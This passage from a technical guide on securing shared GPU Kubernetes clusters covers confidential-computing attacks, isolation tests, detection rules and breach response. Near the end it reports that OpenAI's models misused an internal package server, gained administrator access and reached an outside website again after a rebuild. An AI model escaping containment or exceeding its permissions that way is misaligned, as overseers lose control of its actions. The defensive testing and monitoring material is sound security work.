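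DDRop makes the memory module ignore a write without alerting the processor. The old encrypted data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, so the processor treats it as current. On Intel TDX, researchers used this to turn on debug mode in a victim's VM and copy its memory. They also gave a malicious VM the measurement of a trusted one. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that they demonstrated the memory theft only in TDX's default mode. A stronger optional mode blocks that theft but not the false measurement. Intel and AMD knew about DDRop before publication, and both had already excluded physical attacks from their threat models.

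### Attacks that need only software

Several attacks in 2026 needed no physical access, and AMD treated these as flaws to fix.

| Attack on AMD | Access needed | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricked, April | Control of the host's software | Reading and changing a VM's memory, and false attestation reports |
| Mior, November | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, and a device such as a GPU | The same |
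| Skyfall, November | Control of the hypervisor | A VM's saved register values and a disk-encryption key |

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) shows that misdirecting data inside the processor can make AMD's security processor set up its protections incorrectly. Tom's Hardware reports that AMD released patches for three generations of server processors.

*Mior* exploits a different flaw with a similar effect. When the server starts, the security processor fills in a table of who owns each page of memory. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) explains that the researchers redirected these writes to a graphics card they controlled. This left part of the real table blank, including the entry that protects the table itself. The hypervisor could then turn on debugging in a confidential VM and read its memory. This worked in all 1,000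 attempts. The team tested one current processor and thinks two older generations may also be affected.

AMD's firmware fix for Mior and microcode fix for Skyfall are dated 12 August. Server owners also have to wait for BIOS updates. The Hacker News reported that AMD planned to send manufacturers the platform firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December, so some servers will probably remain exposed into 2027. Checking the firmware version before releasing a key helps if the reported version is genuine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root seed for attestation keys from an older AMD processor, which could undermine that check.

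Attestation can also fail because of the connection rather than the processor. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research in which a client checked a genuine server but sent its data to a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying attestation evidence to an encrypted connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected products including Meta's private processing system for WhatsApp. The C8s paper, published three months earlier, doesn't test its connection method against the attack.

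### Rented machines and machines in the tenant's own building

A cloud provider usually controls the hypervisor, the BIOS and the building. C8s is designed to protect against the provider's hypervisor administrators, but it relies on the provider not to tamper with the hardware. That is reasonable if the hypervisor administrators don't also handle the hardware and the data centre controls access to its racks. C8s doesn't protect the weights if the provider itself wants them or a government orders the provider to hand them over.

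On a rented machine, confidential mode is therefore most useful against a single dishonest administrator or an outsider who has taken over the host. The model's owner should require patched firmware before releasing a key. Chuang and colleagues also suggest accepting evidence only from processors known to be in secure locations, so that an attacker who extracts a key from a second-hand server can't use it to impersonate the provider's machines. GPU marketplaces where anyone can offer a server are a poor place for valuable weights, because the server's owner has plenty of time to install an interposer.

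The company with four workloads is mainly concerned with protecting weights worth $50 million, and DDRop's parts cost $159. If the company considers its cloud provider a likely thief, it should run the model server on its own hardware. If it mainly fears a compromised host, confidential mode is worth using, since the inference overhead can be as low as 1–3% with well-configured software.

A company that keeps its servers in its own building controls who can physically access them. Confidential mode can still protect the company's weights from a remote attacker who controls the host, or from an administrator who can't enter the server room. It adds less protection if a few trusted people administer dedicated nodes, and the company might reasonably decide that the added protection isn't worth the slower training.

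A model developer that installs its model in a customer's building gives that customer control of the software and unlimited time with the hardware. Confidential mode makes casual copying harder, but the developer should assume that a determined customer could extract the weights, and should keep its most valuable models on machines it controls.

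## Testing the boundaries and responding to a breach

A control can be present in a cluster's configuration and have no effect. Six Sandman pods, for example, could reach the internet despite labels for blocked traffic. A provider's certification doesn't show that a cluster's controls work either. CNCF (2026) certifies Kubernetes platforms for AI work through a programme that began with self-assessment and is moving to automated tests. Microsoft (2025) offers evidence of secure access to GPUs as part of its certification. Even a rigorous test of the provider's product would not cover the roles, policies and extensions that a customer adds later.

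### ERNW's three phases

Lehawany and Nobis have repeatedly found weak isolation in customers' clusters that followed standard security advice. Their procedure for finding such weaknesses assumes that the administrator has already applied network policies, RBAC and the Pod Security Standards. It has three phases:

1. **Find out whether tenants share the cluster.** The assessor counts people who reach it through a notebook platform or a build system, and looks for links to other clusters.
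2. **Assess what each tenant can influence.** The assessor lists everything added to core Kubernetes, including the provider's own logging and monitoring. For each component, the assessor works out how a tenant could affect it through the API, the network or the node. Could a tenant use it to read another tenant's data, change how another's workload behaves, or stop that workload?
3. **Address what turns up.** The administrator installs the vendor's fix if one exists, then looks for a ready-made admission policy, and writes a custom one if nothing fits.

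The second phase takes the most work because a tenant's RBAC permissions don't show everything a component does. Some components act on any object with a certain label. Others act without a request, as Istio does when it adds its proxy to new pods. Documentation can leave this behaviour out, so a thorough assessor also reads the component's source code.

### Assessing a shared metrics store

Suppose the company with four workloads collects metrics from its GPU cluster in one instance of Prometheus, a widely used open-source monitoring program. In a September 2026 article for CNCF, two Adobe engineers describe their much larger store, which held metrics from thousands of namespaces.

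The first phase is quick, because the fine-tuning team and the model server's team both use the cluster. In the second phase, each of the three questions turns up a problem:

- **Reading data.** Prometheus doesn't separate queries by namespace, so a tenant who can run one query can run any. The fine-tuning team could see how many requests the model server receives, and GPU memory figures might suggest the size of its model.
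- **Changing behaviour.** Pods publish their own measurements. If Prometheus trusts the labels that a pod attaches, the pod can publish false figures under another team's name and perhaps trigger automatic scaling.
- **Stopping work.** One expensive query can slow the store for everyone, including the administrators who rely on it for alerts.

Adobe had kept tenants out of the store, which was safe but wasteful. One GPU sat idle for eleven days, and the team that owned it couldn't see that it was idle. At the $20 an hour used earlier, the idle time would cost about $5,300.

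In the third phase, there is no patch to install, because Prometheus works this way by design. An admission policy can't stop the queries either, since admission control doesn't inspect reads. The engineers put two open-source proxies in front of the store instead. The first, kube-rbac-proxy, checks the caller's identity and permissions. The second, prom-label-proxy, adds the caller's namespace to every query, so a request for GPU use becomes:

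```
DCGM_FI_DEV_GPU_UTIL{namespace="gpu-team"}
```

A team can also create a MetricAccess object to have its metrics copied into its own Prometheus. With `metricIsolation: true`, the system collects only that team's data, which cuts a typical store from over 10,000 time series to about 300. With `false`, the team's Prometheus holds data from every namespace, and only the query filter protects other teams' data. The team could presumably bypass that filter by querying its Prometheus directly.

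The remedy therefore needs the same testing as the original store. In the engineers' example, the tenant's object has a `metricIsolation` field and a `source` field that names the team. An admission policy should require `metricIsolation` to be `true` and `source` to match the object's namespace. The caller also names its team in a request header, so the tester should put another team's name there and confirm that the proxy rejects the request. Shared log stores need similar separation because pod logs sometimes contain passwords.

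### Tests to run from a tenant's pod

The tester should use an ordinary tenant's service account, pod settings and node pool, since an administrator's credentials would give misleading results.

| Test | Expected result | What a different result means |
|---|---|---|
| List API permissions with `kubectl auth can-i --list` | No credentials, or little more than permission to discover what the API offers | Access to Secrets or a wildcard means the service account has too much power |
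| Contact another tenant's service with `curl -m 5 http://ADDRESS:PORT` | A timeout | Any reply, even an error page, means the network path is open |
| Request credentials from the instance metadata service at 169.254.169.254 | A timeout | The pod can act as its node |
| Submit a privileged pod | Admission control refuses it | The tenant can take over a node |
| Check the kernel of a sandboxed pod with `uname -r` and `dmesg` | gVisor's start-up messages, or a kernel version that differs from the node's | The pod probably runs on the node's kernel |
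| List GPUs with `nvidia-smi -L` and `ls /dev/nvidia*` | Only the assigned GPU, or none if the pod requested none | The pod may be able to use or disrupt another tenant's GPU |

Several of these tests can pass for the wrong reason. A service might be down rather than blocked, so the tester should first confirm that a permitted pod can reach it. Using the service's IP address avoids mistaking a failed name lookup for a working network policy. The tester should run each test with the test pod and the service's pod on the same node, then again with them on different nodes, because the traffic takes different paths.

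The metadata request differs between clouds. For Azure, the documentation for RKE2, a Kubernetes distribution, uses a request for `/metadata/instance` with an API version and the header `Metadata:true`. Without the header, the service returns an error even to a pod that can reach it. On AWS, the tester has to request an IMDSv2 session token, because a plain request can fail even when the pod could get a token. On Google Cloud, a pod with workload identity normally gets a reply, so the tester has to check that the reply contains the pod's own identity and not the node's.

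The result of the privileged pod test is also easy to misjudge. If the API server refuses the pod because the tenant can't create pods at all, the test has checked RBAC, not admission control. The fine-tuning team from earlier can create only jobs. Kubernetes' built-in check enforces its rules on pods, so the API server accepts a job that asks for a privileged container, then refuses the pod that the job tries to create. The tester has to submit a harmless job that asks for a privileged container and confirm that no pod starts.

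Oracle publishes two GPU tests for clusters that use DRA. In the first, a container without a GPU claim runs `nvidia-smi`, and the expected output is "command not found". This is weak evidence of isolation, because the test uses a plain Ubuntu image that doesn't include the program, so the command would fail even if GPU device files were present. NVIDIA's CUDA images also set `NVIDIA_VISIBLE_DEVICES=all`, which under some Container Toolkit configurations gives a pod GPU access even when it has requested none. Repeating the test with one of those images would show whether the cluster has this gap.

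Oracle's second test uses the Kubernetes project's test suite to check that devices reach the right containers. The test requires removing the GPU taint from a node, so the administrator must restore the taint afterwards. A simpler additional test is to start two pods with one GPU each and compare the identifiers that `nvidia-smi -L` lists.

None of these tests covers kernel or driver exploits, so a cluster can pass all six and still be open to an attacker who has one.

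### When to repeat the tests

OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that establishing a security guarantee once is not enough. Gaps appear through mistakes, or through several unrelated changes that combine over days or weeks. The six tests take minutes, so an administrator can run them automatically every day in each node pool. They should also run after any of these changes:

- a new version of Kubernetes, the network plugin or the node's operating system
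- a new GPU driver, Container Toolkit or sandboxed runtime
- a change to roles, admission rules, network policies or cloud firewall settings
- a new tenant, node pool or extension

The ERNW assessment takes longer. It makes sense to do it before installing an extension or a major update to one, and perhaps once a year for the whole cluster.

OpenAI is also developing tools that use its own models to look for ways around its controls. These could find combinations of weaknesses that a fixed list of tests would miss. An organisation that does the same should run the testing agent with narrow credentials in a separate environment, because the Hugging Face attack began in a security evaluation.

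### What to record and alert on

Elastic, which sells security-monitoring software, matched the stages of that attack to its own detection rules. The table lists one or two rules for each stage and the records those rules need.

| Stage | Records needed | Elastic rules |
|---|---|---|
| A worker runs the attacker's code | Processes on the node | Suspicious Child Execution via Web Server |
| The attacker collects credentials | Processes and file access | Environment Variable Secret Collection |
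| The attacker uses them in Kubernetes | API server audit log | Kubernetes Rapid Secret GET Activity Against Multiple Objects |
| The attacker uses them in the cloud | Cloud provider's audit log | AWS EC2 Role GetCallerIdentity from New Source AS Organization |
| The attacker takes over a node | API server audit log | Kubernetes Privileged Pod Created; Kubernetes Pod Created with a Sensitive hostPath Volume |
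| Code contacts outside systems | Name lookups and network connections | DNS Request to Suspicious File Upload/Download Service |

Elastic advises keeping four kinds of alert on, even for trusted programs: a worker starting a shell or downloader, the collection of credentials, the use of those credentials, and connections to unusual destinations. Administrators can silence alerts about routine activity, such as repeated package installations, for particular processes without exempting everything a worker does. Elastic wrote the mapping after the attack and demonstrated part of its product on invented data, so the mapping is a useful checklist but doesn't show that the rules would have caught the attacker in time.

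The Kubernetes rules depend on the audit log, which a self-managed API server doesn't keep until an administrator supplies a policy. A short one could be:

```yaml
apiVersion: audit.k8s.io/v1
kind: Policy
rules:
- level: Request
  verbs: ["create", "update", "patch"]
  resources:
  - group: ""
    resources: ["pods"]
- level: Metadata
```

The first rule records the full contents of new and changed pods, so a responder can see whether any were configured to run with extra privileges. The second records who did what to every other object but omits the contents, because recording Secrets in full would put the keys in the log. The log should go straight to storage that the cluster's credentials can't alter, because an attacker who controls the cluster might otherwise erase it.

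Some events look the same in an attack as in normal work. Microsoft points out that AI pods have legitimate reasons to call the metadata service, so stealing a credential from it looks like a routine request. Blocking pods' access to the service also makes detection easier, because any further attempt to reach it is suspicious. Kubelets request service account tokens all day, so a better warning sign is a request made with a node's identity from an address that doesn't belong to the node.

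GPU activity is harder to see. According to slides from Open Source Summit North America (2026), standard Prometheus can't show how busy a GPU is or how much memory it's using without DCGM, NVIDIA's GPU-monitoring software. Those measurements don't reveal whether a program read data left in the GPU's memory, so operators have to prevent that leak instead of relying on an alert.

The other difficulty is the volume of activity. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports 7,677 attacker actions on 11 July alone, more than five a minute. Nobody can review alerts one by one at that rate, so the monitoring system should group them by node and identity. OpenAI is also adding tripwires. A simple tripwire is a decoy Secret that no program uses, so anyone who reads it is either an attacker or an administrator who can explain why.

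### The order of response

OpenAI now expects staff to pause a model's activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. Cluster operators need a similar rule, with a shorter limit for the worst alerts. At Hugging Face, the cluster's Secrets were first read only half an hour after the privileged pod was created.

Once responders know that a pod is compromised, they should take these steps:

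1. **Isolate the node.** They stop the affected workload from starting new pods, mark the node with `kubectl cordon` so that nothing else lands there, and cut its connections at the cloud firewall. A network policy isn't enough against an attacker with root.
2. **Preserve evidence.** They copy the node's memory if they can, then its disk, along with the pod's definition and the logs. They should not restart the node or use `kubectl drain`, which removes the pods.
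3. **Treat every credential on the node as exposed.** This includes those of pods that have left the node since the attack began.
4. **Revoke the credentials.** Responders issue replacements only to clean nodes, or the attacker could read the new ones.
5. **Rebuild.** They fix the flaw that let the attacker in, create a new node from a trusted image and repeat the tests.

Stopping the workload comes first because Kubernetes replaces most pods about five minutes after it loses contact with their node. If a malicious dataset caused the breach, a replacement parser could open the same dataset on another node.

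Isolation also doesn't affect credentials the attacker has already copied elsewhere, so one responder should start revoking the most powerful ones while another preserves evidence. The disk and memory copies contain secrets, so few people should have access to them. When Hugging Face tried to analyse its attacker's commands with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The company used an open model on its own machines instead, and recommends having one ready before an incident.

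Responders have to disable each type of credential differently. Deleting a pod makes the API server reject that pod's token, but a cloud provider that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept a token issued for that provider until the token expires. Temporary cloud credentials can also keep working unless the administrator ends their sessions. Kubernetes can't revoke an individual kubelet certificate before it expires, so the administrator has to delete the node's record and add an admission rule that rejects changes from that node's identity. Responders also have to replace any signing key the attacker may have taken.

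A rebuild can leave part of the problem in place. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models had misused an internal server that supplies software packages. OpenAI closed the route the models had used to become administrators and brought a rebuilt server online on 6 July 2026 at 01:16 UTC. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, but the models reached an outside website again less than 47 hours after the rebuild.

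### Counting the credentials to revoke

Suppose an attacker takes over a parser pod and gains root on its node, which runs 12 tenant pods. On a mixed node, these are four parser pods, two fine-tuning pods, one model server and five agent sandboxes. On a dedicated node, all 12 are parser pods.

Each parser pod has a temporary credential for one upload but no service account token. The fine-tuning pods share one service account and two fixed keys. The model server has its own service account and four fixed secrets, including the key to the encrypted weights. Each sandbox has one fixed key for an outside service. Both nodes also run three system pods with separate accounts.

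| Credentials to revoke | Mixed node | Dedicated node |
|---|---|---|
| Node's certificate and cloud role | 2 | 2 |
| System pods' service accounts | 3 | 3 |
| Tenants' service accounts | 2 | 0 |
| Temporary credentials for uploads | 4 | 12 |
| Fixed keys and passwords | 11 | 0 |
| **Total** | **22** | **17** |

The totals are fairly close, but the cleanup work and the possible damage differ greatly. The dedicated node's 12 upload credentials expire on their own, and each gives access to only one upload. On the mixed node, someone has to replace 11 fixed secrets and update every program that uses them. Replacing the key to the weights doesn't help if the attacker has already copied the weights from memory.

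The count also has to include any credentials the attacker could have read using these. If one system pod's account on the dedicated node could read a Secret with 136 keys, like the one at Hugging Face, the total would rise from 17 to 153. An account that can create pods anywhere could expose every credential in the cluster, in which case the dedicated node would have done almost nothing to reduce the count.
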